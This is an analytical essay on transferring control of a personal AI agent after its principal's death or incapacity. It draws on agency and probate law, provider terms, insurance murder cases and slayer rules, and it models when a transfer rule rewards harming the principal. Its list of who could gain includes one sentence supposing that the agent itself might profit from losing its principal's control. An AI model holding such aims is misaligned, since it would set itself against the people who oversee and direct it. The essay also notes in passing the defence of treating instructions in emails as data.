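# Who controls an AI agent after its principal dies or is incapacitated: transfer rules that do not reward harm

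## How authority over an AI agent is held, and what death does to it

An AI agent is a software system that can act for someone by spending money, signing documents, sending messages or directing other software. Its principal is the person whose instructions it follows. Such agents are new to consumers. OpenAI released its first, Operator, in January 2025 to order groceries and book flights through a web browser (Noam Kolt, *Governing AI Agents*, 2026). People now give agents longer jobs, which may continue after that person can no longer direct them. When a principal dies or becomes incapacitated (loses, permanently or temporarily, the ability to make or communicate decisions), some rule has to settle who directs the agent next. Hardly anyone has written on this exact question. The nearest law concerns human representatives and inherited property, and applying it to software requires inference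 at several points.

Suppose a woman owns a small company that imports furniture. Her agent moves money among her investments, pays the company's suppliers and answers most of her mail. She dies in her sleep one night. The next morning the agent pays a supplier, sells some shares under her standing instruction to sell above a certain price, and tells a customer that the owner will call on Friday. The software is working as it should. Her subscription has renewed automatically, her passwords still work, and nobody has told the bank that she died.

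### Who controls the agent on Wednesday

Her daughter knows the laptop's passcode, so she can open the agent's window and type instructions, which the agent will probably follow. She has possession of the keys. For another family, the keys might be a password manager, a phone that receives login codes or the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet.

The account exists under a contract between the dead woman and the provider, which supplies the agent and runs the servers it depends on. The provider can suspend the account no matter what the daughter types. If the woman signed up with her company's email address, the company's administrator may also have a claim on the account. Legal ownership of her savings and her shares in the company has passed to her estate, which her will names her brother to manage.

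While she was alive, all of these powers came from her, and nobody had a reason to distinguish them. Now the daughter can give the agent orders without having the right to, and the brother has rights over the money but no way to instruct the agent. The provider can switch the agent off but has no right to run the furniture company. None of them clearly has authority over the agent, meaning a recognised right to direct it.

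A further layer of authority, with no counterpart in older law, is the rule an agent follows for whose messages count as orders. An agent needs such a rule because, unlike a safe that opens for whoever has the combination, it can refuse an order. Its makers supply the rule through training and configuration. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word "principal" for Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build products on the model, and the "users" who talk to it. Whether someone counts as an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation. The passage warns the model to be suspicious of unverified claims to speak for Anthropic, but it does not tie the user's role to one named person or provide for a user's death.

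In the furniture importer's case, that makes the daughter at the laptop the user. Her brother is in a weaker position, even if he emails a scan of the will to her address, where the agent reads the mail. Anthropic classes emails and documents as information, and wants the model to take account of instructions inside them without obeying them directly. This is a sensible defence against strangers who plant commands in messages. But in this case, which Anthropic does not discuss there, it also gives the person at the keyboard more authority over the agent than the person with the legal papers, unless the product's developer has added an identity check.

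### What the law ends and what it passes on

Kolt takes his legal definition of agency from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the leading summary of American common law on the subject. Agency is a fiduciary relationship, meaning that the agent must act in the principal's interest. It arises when both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. A dead principal cannot exercise the control this definition requires.

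The usual instrument is a power of attorney, a document that authorises a human agent to act in the principal's place. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023), one state's version of a model statute, gives the standard rules. Every power of attorney terminates when the principal dies. An ordinary one also terminates when the principal becomes incapacitated. A durable power survives incapacity, which is why people sign one before an operation or in old age, but it too stops at death. (A human agent who acts in good faith, not yet knowing of the death, still binds the estate.)

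When someone dies, responsibility for their affairs passes to what American statutes call a personal representative, who is the executor named in the will or, if there is no will, an administrator. The representative normally needs a court's letter of appointment before banks and companies will cooperate. If a living person loses capacity, a court can appoint a conservator to manage their estate.

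Authority can therefore change hands twice in a short time. If the furniture importer had had a stroke on Tuesday instead, a daughter with a durable power of attorney could legally have run her mother's affairs, presumably including the agent. If the mother died three weeks later, the daughter's power would end that day. Until the court appointed the brother, no one would have clear authority, and the agent would go on paying suppliers.

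The rule that ends a human agent's authority when the principal dies probably does not, by its own force, end an AI agent's. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), argue that AI agents are fundamentally software and that courts and engineers should not apply agency law to them directly. They instead treat that law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet through software design. On their view, the agent was never a legal person, so it has no legal power to lose when the principal dies, and the program keeps running. Kolt relies more heavily on agency law to identify the problems, but he also doubts that its usual remedies will work on systems that act at great speed and make decisions nobody can interpret. Both accounts leave the importer's estate with a sound principle, that delegated authority ends when the principal dies, but no mechanism to stop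 the software. A human bookkeeper who hears that the owner has died knows to stop and ask, but an AI agent will do so only if someone has built that in.

### The right to read and the right to command

The *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015) is an American statute that covers a dead person's online accounts. It was drafted by the Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers who write model laws for the states. Most states have adopted it, according to *The Unfinished Digital Estate* (Flanagan, Kiser and Saxe, 2026), a report for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity. The act serves personal representatives, conservators, trustees and holders of powers of attorney. It does not help relatives or friends who have none of these roles.

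The act settles conflicts between instructions by rank. A choice the user made through the company's own online tool comes first, provided the user could change it at any time. A will, trust or power of attorney comes next, followed by the company's terms of service and then the act's default rules. The person a user names in an online tool, the "designated recipient", may do much of what an executor does, but the Uniform Law Commission notes in its comments that the law does not hold that person to a fiduciary's standard of conduct. Giving the highest rank to a choice that carries lighter duties is a greater drawback for agents than for photographs.

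These people receive access to a "digital asset", which the act defines as an electronic record in which an individual has a right or interest. Records include stored information, and information includes computer programs and software, so an agent's saved instructions, memory files and logs would probably qualify wherever the principal had rights in them. But the definition excludes the underlying asset unless that asset is itself an electronic record. In the drafters' example of a bank account, the act gives an executor access to the online statements but does not affect the power to move the money, which comes from probate and banking law. The drafters add in their comment that access does not mean the fiduciary may carry out transactions with the asset.

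This leaves a large gap when the account runs an agent that can act. A company that receives a valid request may, at its sole discretion, grant full access to the account, grant partial access, or hand over a copy of the records. Because a copy satisfies the act, the importer's brother could end up with a complete file of everything her agent wrote and stored, but no way to tell it to stop selling shares. The act also does not oblige the company to let him take over his sister's contract. It does support a request to close the account, so his firmest right over the agent is to end it, which is a poor option if the agent is halfway through paying the importer's staff.

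By default, an executor gets only a catalogue of the dead user's messages, with names, addresses, dates and times. Reading the contents requires the user's consent or a court order. The brother could therefore see that the agent wrote to a customer at nine on Wednesday, but not what it promised.

The rules have this emphasis because people drafted them after families had fought email companies for letters and photographs. John Ajemian died in a bicycle crash in 2006, and his siblings, as personal representatives, asked Yahoo for his mail. In 2017 the highest court in Massachusetts held that federal privacy law did not forbid Yahoo to release it, but the ruling did not require Yahoo to do so, as an unsigned 2026 article on the blog veda.ng recounts. Those eleven years of argument concerned mail stored on a server, so nobody had to consider what the mailbox might do in the meantime.

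### Acting for someone and acting as them

The act prohibits a fiduciary from using the access to impersonate the user, a rule that bears directly on agents. Yet delegation on much of the internet works by impersonation. The helper logs in with the principal's password, and the bank or shop sees only the principal. Flanagan and colleagues distinguish this from acting "on behalf of" a person, where the helper has a separate identity and the record shows who acted and for whom. Most online systems cannot distinguish a person from someone else using that person's credentials, so families write passwords down and share them. As one result, their report mentions that in June 2025 a dead US congressman's social media account promoted a candidate for his seat.

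The technology to do better already exists. A token is a digital pass that one service issues and others accept. A standard called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange lets a system swap one token for another with a different scope or holder. The new token can record who is acting for whom, in what role, for which tasks and until what date, and its issuer can revoke it. Apple already does something similar when an account holder dies. A "legacy contact" receives a unique credential that opens some of the account's data, but not the passwords stored in it.

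The distinction matters more for AI agents, though Flanagan and colleagues draw it mainly for human helpers. If the importer's agent logs in to the bank as the importer, the bank cannot tell Wednesday's payment from one she made herself, so once it learns of her death it must freeze everything or nothing. If the agent has its own token, limited to suppliers and to a monthly sum, the bank can cancel the share sales and let the payroll run. The brother could also direct the agent under his own name instead of pretending to be his sister.

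A token cannot detect a death, however. Someone has to tell the issuer, and the issuer has to believe it. Here the March 2026 report found almost nothing in place. Its authors list the missing parts:

- a common way to express delegated rights, and events such as a death certificate or the appointment of an executor;
- a trustworthy channel through which a company can check that a person has died or lost capacity, and take the finding back if it was wrong;
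- delegation that works across different companies and takes effect only on death or incapacity.

No protocol yet lets a provider receive notice that a user has died or become incapacitated and then give access to the people the user chose. In the OpenID Foundation's *Why digital estates need standards, and why we need them now* (2026), Dean Saxe, one of the report's editors, said that the industry has standards for authentication, authorisation and digital consent, and needs the same coordinated approach for what happens when users die. The same statement puts the wait for a death certificate at 10 to 12 business days, which is a long time for an agent that works every day.

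A group within the OpenID Foundation is drafting a specification for delegated authority that explicitly covers AI agents, though it does not deal specifically with death. Flanagan and colleagues also propose independent "digital estate services". These would keep each person's list of chosen managers, confirm the death or incapacity under the terms of the estate plan, check the managers' identities, and only then issue them credentials. Each provider would still decide what the credentials give access to, and some might even allow impersonation. The proposal addresses the notice problem well, but it covers only access to the owner's data and assets, so it leaves open what a manager may order a working agent to do.

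### What the providers' contracts provide

Without a standard, much depends on the contract with the provider. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect from 1 January, do not mention a user's death, but several clauses would affect what happens after one. Users may not share their credentials or make the account available to anyone else, so the daughter at the laptop violates the terms as soon as she uses the account. Users also may not assign or transfer their rights, and any attempt to do so is void. It is unclear whether a court would apply that bar to an executor, who takes over by law rather than by private agreement. The user owns both what she typed and what the system produced, so her estate may well own every letter the agent wrote but have no right to the account.

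Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) resemble OpenAI's on sharing but go further on agents. They define "Actions" that the service takes on the user's behalf and make the user responsible for all of them. The clauses on accounts, Actions and subscriptions contain no procedure for a user's death, and a subscription renews and charges the card until the user cancels. As written, the terms still make a woman who died on Tuesday responsible for what her agent does on Wednesday. Her share sales would need a different arrangement in any case, because Anthropic bars consumers from relying on these Actions to buy or sell securities. Both companies have separate terms for business customers and for developers who connect their own software to the models.

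Both companies have ways to move control from one person to another. Both let an employer's administrator take over an account that someone opened with a work email address. OpenAI's terms for teachers also let the manager of a shared workspace transfer management rights to another member. These transfers serve employers and living colleagues. At the furniture company, an administrator takeover could give control of the dead owner's agent to whoever runs the email system.

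Older consumer services have forms for a user's death, but the forms predate AI agents. Google's Inactive Account Manager lets a user name people who will receive chosen data after a set period of inactivity. According to an unsigned article on veda.ng, Google's public help pages do not list the memory of its Gemini assistant among the things a user can pass on, and Microsoft's page on passing on stored files does not mention the memory of its Copilot assistant. According to the same article, OpenAI still had no public form for a user's death. OpenAI's own terms are consistent with that last point.

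Inactivity is also a doubtful trigger once an agent is involved. The article reports that Google looks for signs of activity such as logins and Gmail use. An agent that answers the dead woman's mail every morning may produce those signs and indefinitely delay the handover she arranged. OpenAI's power to close idle accounts is similarly limited, because it covers only unpaid accounts with no activity for over a year.

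Some practice will fill this gap even if nobody designs one. A provider that obeys whoever is typing favours whoever is in the principal's home. One that waits for a court favours the heir, and one that lets the agent run favours whoever gains from the standing instructions. Under each practice, a particular person gains from the principal's death or a finding of incapacity, and that person may be able to cause it or forge proof of it. Inheritance has always carried this danger, which is why the law has slayer rules that stop a killer from taking property through the killing. The danger is greater with an agent that can spend, sign and command, because its next controller gains those powers as well as property. A transfer rule, the full set of conditions that decide when authority passes, to whom and with what limits, therefore also determines who gains from the principal's death or incapacity.

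## When a transfer rule pays someone to harm the principal

A transfer rule rewards harm when somebody can expect to gain by removing the principal. That person could kill, injure or drug her, frighten her into stepping aside, or convince a doctor that she has lost capacity when she has not. The expected gain from each depends on the chance of success, the chance of exposure and the penalty. *Unsafe insurance* (Dalko, 2017) analysed the expected payout from murdering someone for life insurance. Applying this kind of calculation to control of an AI agent is an inference, though a small one.

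Take any one person who might act, and let:

- A be what that person gains if the principal goes now, compared with later or never;
- s be the chance that the attempt works;
- d be the chance that an investigation establishes the person's guilt;
- U be the value the person extracts before then and nobody can recover;
- C be the expected punishment, plus the cost and risk of trying.

Harm pays when

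s[(1 − d)A + dU] > C

If the attempt succeeds, the probability that nobody proves it and the person keeps all of A is 1 − d. With probability d, someone proves it, and the person loses whatever can be legally recovered and keeps U. A failed attempt gains nothing, so s multiplies the whole bracket. U is normally part of A, so if A is zero, the person has nothing to extract early.

The figures below are invented and start from A = 10, U = 5, s = 0.8 and d = 0.6, in arbitrary units.

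| Change to the rule | Calculation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 × (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5) | 5.6 |
| Better detection only (d = 0.9) | 0.8 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5) | 4.4 |
| No use of the agent before a finding (U = 0) | 0.8 × 0.4 × 10 | 3.2 |
| No early use, and A cut to a third | 0.8 × 0.4 × 3.33 | 1.07 |
| Nothing to gain (A = 0) | 0 | 0 |

Better detection helps little while U stays at 5. Even if the police solved every case, the expected gain would be 0.8 × 5 = 4, because the killer would already have spent the money. Detection matters much more when nobody can use the agent before a finding. U is then zero, and raising d from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts the expected gain from 3.2 to 0.8.

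Whether harm benefits the person who does it still depends on C. Suppose C is 4 for a murder and 1 for a false report of incapacity, with the other figures unchanged (these values are also invented). Blocking early use then makes the murder a net loss, since 3.2 is less than 4. The false report still brings a small net gain after A has shrunk to a third. A gain of zero removes the incentive for both, even if nobody is ever caught.

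### Who can gain

In the furniture importer's family, suspicion would fall on whoever takes over the agent. But A can be positive for people who inherit nothing:

- The named successor receives the agent's powers sooner, and for certain.
- Those next in line gain if both the principal and the named successor drop out. If the daughter comes first and the brother second, he profits most from a death for which she takes the blame.
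- A rival may simply want the agent stopped. It might be underbidding him for stock, or pursuing him for a debt.
- A faction may prefer the next principal. Managers who expect the daughter to be a softer owner have a stake in her mother's death, and the stakes are greater where agents help to run a large company or a state.
- The provider might go on collecting fees from an account nobody supervises, or escape a costly customer.
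- The agent itself could gain, if its training has left it with aims that a different principal, or none, would obstruct less.

A rule that relies on taking the prize back does little to deter the rival. A court can withhold a daughter's inheritance, but a competitor inherits nothing and keeps the customers he won while the agent was silent. For him U is close to A, so the formula gives roughly sA, or 8 with the invented figures, however good the police are. Only punishment or a lawsuit for damages could deter him.

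The rival gains little by causing the principal's death if the agent keeps working afterward. But if the agent keeps working at full capacity, the successor has more to gain from the death. Freezing the agent completely removes the successor's early gain but gives the rival what he wanted. A sound rule therefore has to let some work continue while withholding the powers that would enrich whoever takes over.

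### Why an heir gains by hurrying

Someone who will inherit anyway still has a reason to remove the principal, because an heir who waits will inherit later and might not inherit at all. A includes this incentive because it is defined by comparing removal now with removal later or never.

Suppose the daughter expects to inherit control worth 100 in twenty years. If each year of waiting makes it worth 5 per cent less to her, it is worth about 36 to her now. If she also sees a 30 per cent chance that her mother will name someone else, sell the company or outlive her, that falls to about 25. With these invented figures, immediate control is worth about 75 more to her than waiting, even though she is already the heir.

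Some people have killed because they feared losing an inheritance. The Australian criminologist Belinda Parker studied 149 solved homicides and sorted them by motive. Seven of the intimate partner killings she examined, or 23 per cent, were for gain, according to The Conversation's *Why some people in non-violent relationships kill their partners*. Women committed or arranged five of the seven, because they wanted insurance money and assets or believed that a divorce would cut them out of a will. In a summary of the research from her university, QUT (2018), Parker named the drawing up of a new will as a situation of risk for some men. Seven cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that an heir can become dangerous when the inheritance looks insecure. A principal who tells her successor that she is thinking of replacing him puts him in the same position.

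The speed of a transfer probably matters more for an agent than for an estate. An estate usually passes through a court before the heirs can touch it, but a carelessly designed transfer tool could hand over an agent in an afternoon. The new controller could then order payments, sign contracts and delete records before anyone asked how the principal died, so a fast handover raises U as well as A.

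### Removing the prize beforehand

The law can weaken the motive by confiscating a killer's gain afterwards, as slayer rules do, or by ensuring that the death brings no gain. Confiscation depends on a finding of guilt, so it fails when a murder passes for an accident, and it comes too late for whatever the killer has already used up. A rule that lowers A reduces the motive without requiring anyone to be found guilty.

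Lawmakers have tried the second approach in life insurance for two and a half centuries, mainly by requiring an insurable interest, which means that whoever takes out a policy on another person's life must stand to lose something by that person's death. Britain's *Life Assurance Act 1774*, which is still in force, voids any policy made for the benefit of someone with no interest in the insured life. It also requires the policy to name the people who have an interest or stand to benefit, and it limits what they can recover to the value of that interest. Parliament said it was worried about a "mischievous kind of gaming", and the Act does not mention murder. But the limit on recovery still bears directly on A, because a lender who can collect no more than he loses by the borrower's death does not profit from it.

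In *Helmetag v. Miller* (1884), the Supreme Court of Alabama made the danger to life explicit, reasoning that a life insurance policy held by a stranger creates a constant temptation to commit "the most atrocious of crimes". Alabama's modern insurance code, as quoted in Lankford's *Alabama* (2017), recognises an insurable interest when the policyholder can reasonably expect to benefit financially from the other person's continued life, health or safety, or when the two are close relatives with a substantial interest arising from love and affection.

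The affection test is the weak point, because affection is hard to measure and people do kill their relatives for money. Lee's *62% of Perpetrators in High-Value Life Insurance Fraud Are Family Members Trusted* reports on South Korean frauds that targeted large death payouts. In 2015, one woman in financial trouble poisoned her husband's drink with pesticide and collected 450 million won. She spent it on luxuries, remarried, insured her new husband, poisoned him too and collected another 530 million. In the formula's terms, d was low the first time and U was the whole payout.

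For AI agents, a test of family closeness would therefore exclude strangers but allow most of the people who have the opportunity to harm the principal. *Helmetag* also placed no limit on a person's interest in their own life, and a principal who names her own successor is close to insuring herself. The cap on recovery applies better to AI agents. A successor who receives enough authority to pay the staff and close the accounts, but none to enrich himself, has a small A regardless of his feelings. Dividing control among several people can similarly reduce each person's share.

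Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts on future events, recently offered one that paid out if Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, was out of office by a certain date. After reports that he had been killed, many traders expected full payment, but Kalshi settled at the last price before his death, under an exception in its market rules. Trading had reached about $21.7 million before the halt on 28 February, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*, and on 2 March the company filed an amendment adding this method to its general rulebook. Under this method, the death itself adds nothing to the payout, although the last price may already include a rise caused by rumours of an attack.

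Traders were furious, and Michigan Public (2026) quotes one who complained of a "fine-print" exception. Their surprise shows a flaw in the design. Someone deciding whether to cause a death acts on the payout they expect, so an exception they haven't noticed won't deter them. The A in the formula is therefore the gain the potential killer expects.

American regulators have since moved towards blocking such contracts earlier. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission approved a rule on 4 December 2026 that does not ban them automatically. But the commission expects to find contracts that settle directly on assassination, terrorism or war contrary to the public interest in the overwhelming majority of cases, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). The trade news site PYMNTS described an earlier proposal that would have allowed bets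 on a leader's departure if they specified causes such as resignation or natural death. A transfer rule with the same exception would reward anyone who could make a murder look natural.

### A child's murder in Alabama

The Supreme Court of Alabama's *Liberty National Life Insurance Company v. Weldon* (1957) concerns what an insurer owes a person whose death it has made profitable to someone else. Shirley Weldon was two and a half. Her aunt by marriage, a nurse named Earle Dennison, lived in another town and saw her only occasionally. Between December 1951 and April 1952, three insurers issued policies on Shirley's life, for $500, $5,000 and $1,000, all payable to Dennison. On 1 May 1952, Dennison visited the family and gave Shirley an orange drink and then Coca-Cola. Shirley died of arsenic poisoning that day. While she lay dying in the hospital where Dennison worked, Dennison drove about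 twelve miles to pay the premium on a policy that was about to lapse.

Shirley's father sued the insurers. Under Alabama law, the relationship alone did not give an aunt an insurable interest in her niece's life, and Dennison was only an aunt by marriage. The jury awarded $75,000, all of it punitive, and the court refused to reduce the award.

The judges held that an insurer must take reasonable care to avoid issuing such a policy, a question that no earlier court had decided, as far as they knew. The companies had treated the insurable-interest rule as a protection for themselves that let them refuse payment after someone had died. The judges answered that the rule exists to protect human life, and that these policies "are illegal because they are dangerous".

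The insurers also argued that a void policy could not tempt anyone, because it was worthless and everyone is presumed to know the law. The court rejected this because Dennison believed the policies were valid when she killed. Her crime also did not relieve the insurers of responsibility. Someone whose carelessness gives a criminal an opportunity is usually not liable for the crime unless they should have foreseen it. The insurers should have foreseen this one, because courts had been describing the temptation for decades.

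The insurers' last general defence was that checking would be an impossible burden. The court pointed out that all three policies allowed the company to demand proof of insurable interest at some point. If a company could ask for that proof after a death to save money, it could also ask before issuing the policy, when the answer might prevent a death.

The companies asked very little before selling the policies. The parents did not know that any of the policies existed. Read most favourably to the father, the evidence showed that he had told one insurance agent he wanted nobody insuring his children. Another company required a medical certificate, and Dennison got one from a doctor in a different town who had never seen the child. The court thought the false certificate irrelevant because it concerned Shirley's health, not whether Dennison had an interest in her life.

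### What the case suggests for providers

Suppose a provider lets anyone who is logged in to an account name a successor on the settings page. The principal receives no notice, and the successor takes control by uploading a death certificate. The importer's daughter, who knows the laptop's passcode, could name herself in a minute. She would then stand to profit from her mother's death without her mother knowing, which is nearly the position Dennison was in.

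Under the reasoning in *Weldon*, it would not help the provider much that a designation made without the principal's consent is void, or that the law takes a killer's gains away, because the daughter may believe that the designation will work. A death certificate would be as irrelevant as Shirley's medical certificate, because it proves that someone has died but does not show who had the right to profit. The useful time to check is when the designation is made, when the provider could confirm it with the principal through a separate channel. The provider could also tell her of every later change and refuse to let a successor's own login create or enlarge the successor's powers.

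It is much less certain that a court would impose liability. *Weldon* is one state's decision about insurance, and the policies in it were already illegal under a rule that courts had long justified by the risk of murder. No comparable rule covers successor pages. A mother who knowingly names her daughter has also consented to the arrangement, which Shirley's parents never did. OpenAI and Anthropic have issued nothing like an insurance policy. Their carelessness would be the lack of any procedure for a user's death in their consumer terms, and a plaintiff would find it harder to show that this omission created the temptation.

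Dalko goes further than the court and treats this as a product safety problem. *Unsafe insurance* draws on 179 court cases of murder for insurance, compares life insurance with food and cars, and proposes that insurers recall policies that create a temptation to kill. Dalko argues that the risk can come from the insurance agent who sold the policy as well as from the beneficiary. A recall would be easier for software than for cars, since a provider can withdraw a dangerous transfer tool from every account at once.

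### How often people kill for gain

Court cases show that such killings happen, but not how often. The best figures found for older victims come from Canada, where police report the main motive for homicides. Statistics Canada's *Senior victims of family-related homicide, by sex of victim* covers people aged 65 and over killed by relatives between 2006 and 2016. Of the 169 victims for whom police recorded a motive, six (4 per cent) were killed for financial gain. Arguments accounted for 35 per cent, and frustration, anger or despair for 34 per cent.

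An overlapping table for 2000 to 2010, Statistics Canada's *Senior victims of homicide, by family and non-family homicide*, lists 11 killings for gain by family members (7 per cent) and 61 by friends, acquaintances and strangers (32 per cent). Killings for gain include robberies as well as killings for insurance or an inheritance, so the higher figure may consist largely of robberies. In both tables, quarrels are a much more common motive than inheritance.

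These percentages are probably too low for planned killings, though nobody knows by how much. The 2000–2010 table leaves out unsolved homicides, and neither table can include a murder that a doctor recorded as a natural death. Killers who want money have more reason than most to disguise the death. Asia Economy's *Husband Sentenced to 40 Years for Killing Wife and Faking Traffic Accident* reports that a South Korean court sentenced a man to 40 years for planning his wife's death and disguising it as a traffic accident to claim insurance money. If the disguise had worked, the death would have counted as an accident. Savage also cautions in *Police-reported family violence against seniors in Canada, 2018* that police data capture the circumstances of family killings poorly.

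Parker's 23 per cent and Canada's 4 per cent are not directly comparable, because Parker counted killings of partners of any age in a small sample, while the Canadian table covers killings of older people by any relative. Neither figure can be used as a probability for the importer's family.

The other quantities are no better known. For d, *Murder in Families* (Bureau of Justice Statistics, 1994) offers a rough starting point. It covers more than 8,000 homicides in large American urban counties and reports that courts convicted 76 per cent of the defendants charged with murdering a relative. But d must also allow for killings that never lead to a charge. If four in five killings led to a charge (an invented figure), d would be about 0.6. The data are more than thirty years old, and d may be far lower for a poisoning that looks like heart failure than for a shooting.

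The formula does not apply to most killings within families. A son who kills his father in a rage has calculated nothing, so no transfer rule would have stopped him. People who do calculate may do it badly. Dennison killed for insurance policies worth $6,500 in total, and the state executed her. Any realistic C should have stopped her, but she presumably thought nobody would find the arsenic.

The formula is still useful for comparing rules, because removing a gain from harm makes harm less attractive whatever the true probabilities are. A provider's rule also covers a great many principals, so even if only a tiny fraction of successors would consider murder, the rule will apply to some of them.

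The evidence is thinnest for lesser harms, which may be more likely. The homicide tables do not count relatives who exaggerate a mother's confusion to her doctor, or who wear her down until she hands over the account. They face a much smaller C than a murderer, so a gain too small to make anyone kill could still be enough to make them do these things. They also may not think they are doing anything wrong.

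## Taking authority away from a successor who kills or abuses

A principal usually wants her successor to have real powers, so even a careful transfer rule will leave someone with something to gain from her death. For inherited property, slayer rules address this through forfeiture, meaning that a person loses a benefit because of how they obtained it. These rules were developed for wills and insurance policies, so applying them to control of an AI agent is an inference.

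### Elmer Palmer's inheritance

American judges first had to decide whether they could impose such a rule without a statute. Blackwell (2004), in *Property*, begins the American history with *New York Mutual Life Insurance Co. v. Armstrong*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1886. A man had insured his own life and assigned the policy to someone who later murdered him. Justice Field wrote that the killer had forfeited every right under the policy, even if he had obtained it for proper reasons, and that paying him would be "a reproach to the jurisprudence of the country".

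*Riggs v. Palmer* (1889) was a harder case than an insurance dispute because the legislature made the law of wills, while judges had always made much of the contract law that governs insurance. In 1880 Francis Palmer signed a will that left small sums to his two daughters and most of his estate to his grandson Elmer. Two years later Elmer, who was 16 and feared that his grandfather would change the will, poisoned him. The daughters sued. New York's statute on wills had no exception for murderers, and Francis had signed his will in the proper form.

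New York's highest court ruled against Elmer by five votes to two. Judge Robert Earl reasoned that legislators cannot foresee everything, and that they would have excluded murderers if they had thought of it. He concluded that judges should read the statute together with the old maxim that nobody may profit from their own wrong. Judge John Clinton Gray dissented, arguing that Palmer had done all that the law required and that the legislature had made no exception that covered Elmer. He added that the criminal law already punished murder, and that taking the inheritance as well would add a penalty no statute authorised.

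Gray's view was influential for a time. According to Blackwell, only a few states followed New York at first. In 1913, Oklahoma's highest court allowed half of a murdered woman's estate to pass to her husband, who had killed her and then himself, and through him to his father. The judges thought changing the rule was the legislature's job, and the legislature changed it two years later.

The dissent matters for AI agents because software applies conditions much as Gray applied the statute. A provider's handover tool that requires only a death certificate and a matching name will give Elmer control of the agent. No judge reviews the transfer to apply Earl's maxim, so the people who write the transfer rule have to include the exception.

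### What the model American statute takes away

The fullest version of the exception is section 2-803 of the Uniform Probate Code, a model inheritance law for the states. The Maine Legislature has enacted it almost word for word as *§2-802. Effect of homicide on intestate succession, wills, trusts, joint assets*.

The rule covers killings that are "felonious and intentional". The drafters' comment, reprinted in *Section 2-803. Effect of Homicide on Intestate Succession* (2015), excludes accidental manslaughter but includes accomplices and co-conspirators. A successor who hires a killer therefore loses as much as one who kills personally.

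The killer loses any share of the estate that the law would otherwise give them as a relative or spouse. The killing also cancels gifts to the killer in a will, trust, insurance policy or similar document, provided the victim alone had the power to cancel them, even if she no longer had the mental capacity to use it. If the two jointly owned property that would have passed entirely to the survivor, the law splits it equally and the killer keeps half.

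Under the clause most useful for AI agents, the killing revokes any nomination of the killer "to serve in any fiduciary or representative capacity", including as executor, trustee or (human) agent. The law therefore already takes away control as well as wealth. The clause may not clearly cover someone the principal named on a provider's settings page, because the law on digital assets does not hold that person to a fiduciary's standard. A court could still use the section's catch-all, which applies the no-profit principle to any wrongful gain the other clauses miss.

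A conviction settles the question once the killer has no appeals left. Without one, any interested person can ask the probate court to decide whether the suspect would, more likely than not, be criminally accountable. An acquittal does not prevent this, because a criminal conviction requires stronger proof. The drafters add that in many cases nobody is prosecuted because the killer has committed suicide. Some states require a conviction, according to the New York Law Journal's *The Rob Reiner Family Tragedy And the ‘Slayer Rule of Law* (2026). A transfer rule that copied them would leave a killer in control of the agent whenever prosecutors failed to win a conviction.

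The section uses two legal fictions to determine who takes the killer's place. Property passes as if the killer had disclaimed (refused) it, and an office passes as if the killer had died before the victim. If the furniture importer had named her daughter to direct her agent, with her brother next, and the daughter killed her, the brother would take over without a new designation.

### English law and the killer's family

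According to Blackwell, a convicted felon in England once forfeited his goods and land, and "corruption of blood" stopped his heirs from inheriting through him. Parliament abolished these penalties in stages between 1814 and 1870. The courts then developed a narrower forfeiture rule, which prevents criminals from profiting from their crimes.

The modern English rule can apply to manslaughter by someone who did not intend to kill, which section 2-803 does not cover, but the Forfeiture Act 1982 lets a court reduce or cancel the forfeiture after considering how the killer and the victim behaved. Murderers cannot use the Act, and other convicted killers must apply within three months of conviction. Sally Challen killed her husband with a hammer after decades of coercive control. The Court of Appeal quashed her murder conviction, prosecutors accepted a plea of manslaughter, and in 2020 a High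 Court judge granted her relief from forfeiture.

A second Act, passed in 2011, protects killers' children. It followed a case in which a man murdered both his parents, who left no wills. His young son could not inherit from them, because a grandchild took a share only if his own parent was dead, and the murderer was alive. The Act treats the killer as having died first, which lets the grandchild inherit.

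### Killings that come out of abuse or illness

Elmer Palmer killed for the money, but *Killers Shouldn't Inherit from Their Victims* (Spivack, 2013) argues that killings involving an inheritance usually arise from domestic abuse or severe mental illness. Spivack reasons that courts and social services offer little help to people trapped in either situation, so they should not take an inheritance from someone whose only means of escape was to kill. This is consistent with *Let's Get Serious* (Spivack, 2011), which proposed that spousal abuse itself should bar the abuser from inheriting.

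The public seems to share some of this view. Vars (2023), in *The Slayer Rule*, ran the first empirical test of the rule's assumptions. The study presented twelve scenarios to more than a thousand people and asked either what would be fair or what the dead person would have wanted. Vars concluded that the rule should not apply to assisted suicide, self-defence or killings caused by mental illness. The questions were about inheritance, so people might answer differently about a killer who wants to run the victim's company.

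Brewer (2020) describes a split among the states over whether killers with an insanity defence can benefit from the death, and uses *Laborers' Pension Fund v. Miscevic* to illustrate the strict side. In that case, an Illinois woman lost her claim to her husband's pension benefits even though the criminal court had found her not guilty of his murder by reason of insanity. Sevier's *Kooky Collects* explains that California, by contrast, lets some mentally ill killers inherit.

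A transfer rule can avoid part of this dispute by treating control of the agent separately from property. A woman who kills a violent husband may need the house and savings to live on, which strengthens Spivack's argument, but she has a weaker claim to direct the agent that pays his employees. Losing a nomination is also a lighter penalty than losing an inheritance, since nobody owns the right to direct another person's agent. The rule could therefore remove control of the agent after any unlawful killing, including one by a person whom a court finds insane, and leave the property to the ordinary slayer statute. If the agent also runs the couple's household, the widow would need her own access to the household's money, which a court could grant without letting her direct the agent's other work.

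### Abuse without a killing

A rule that covers only killing does not affect relatives who drain an account or wear down a parent. Piel (2015) reports in *Expanding Slayer Statutes to Elder Abuse* that several states have widened their slayer statutes for this reason.

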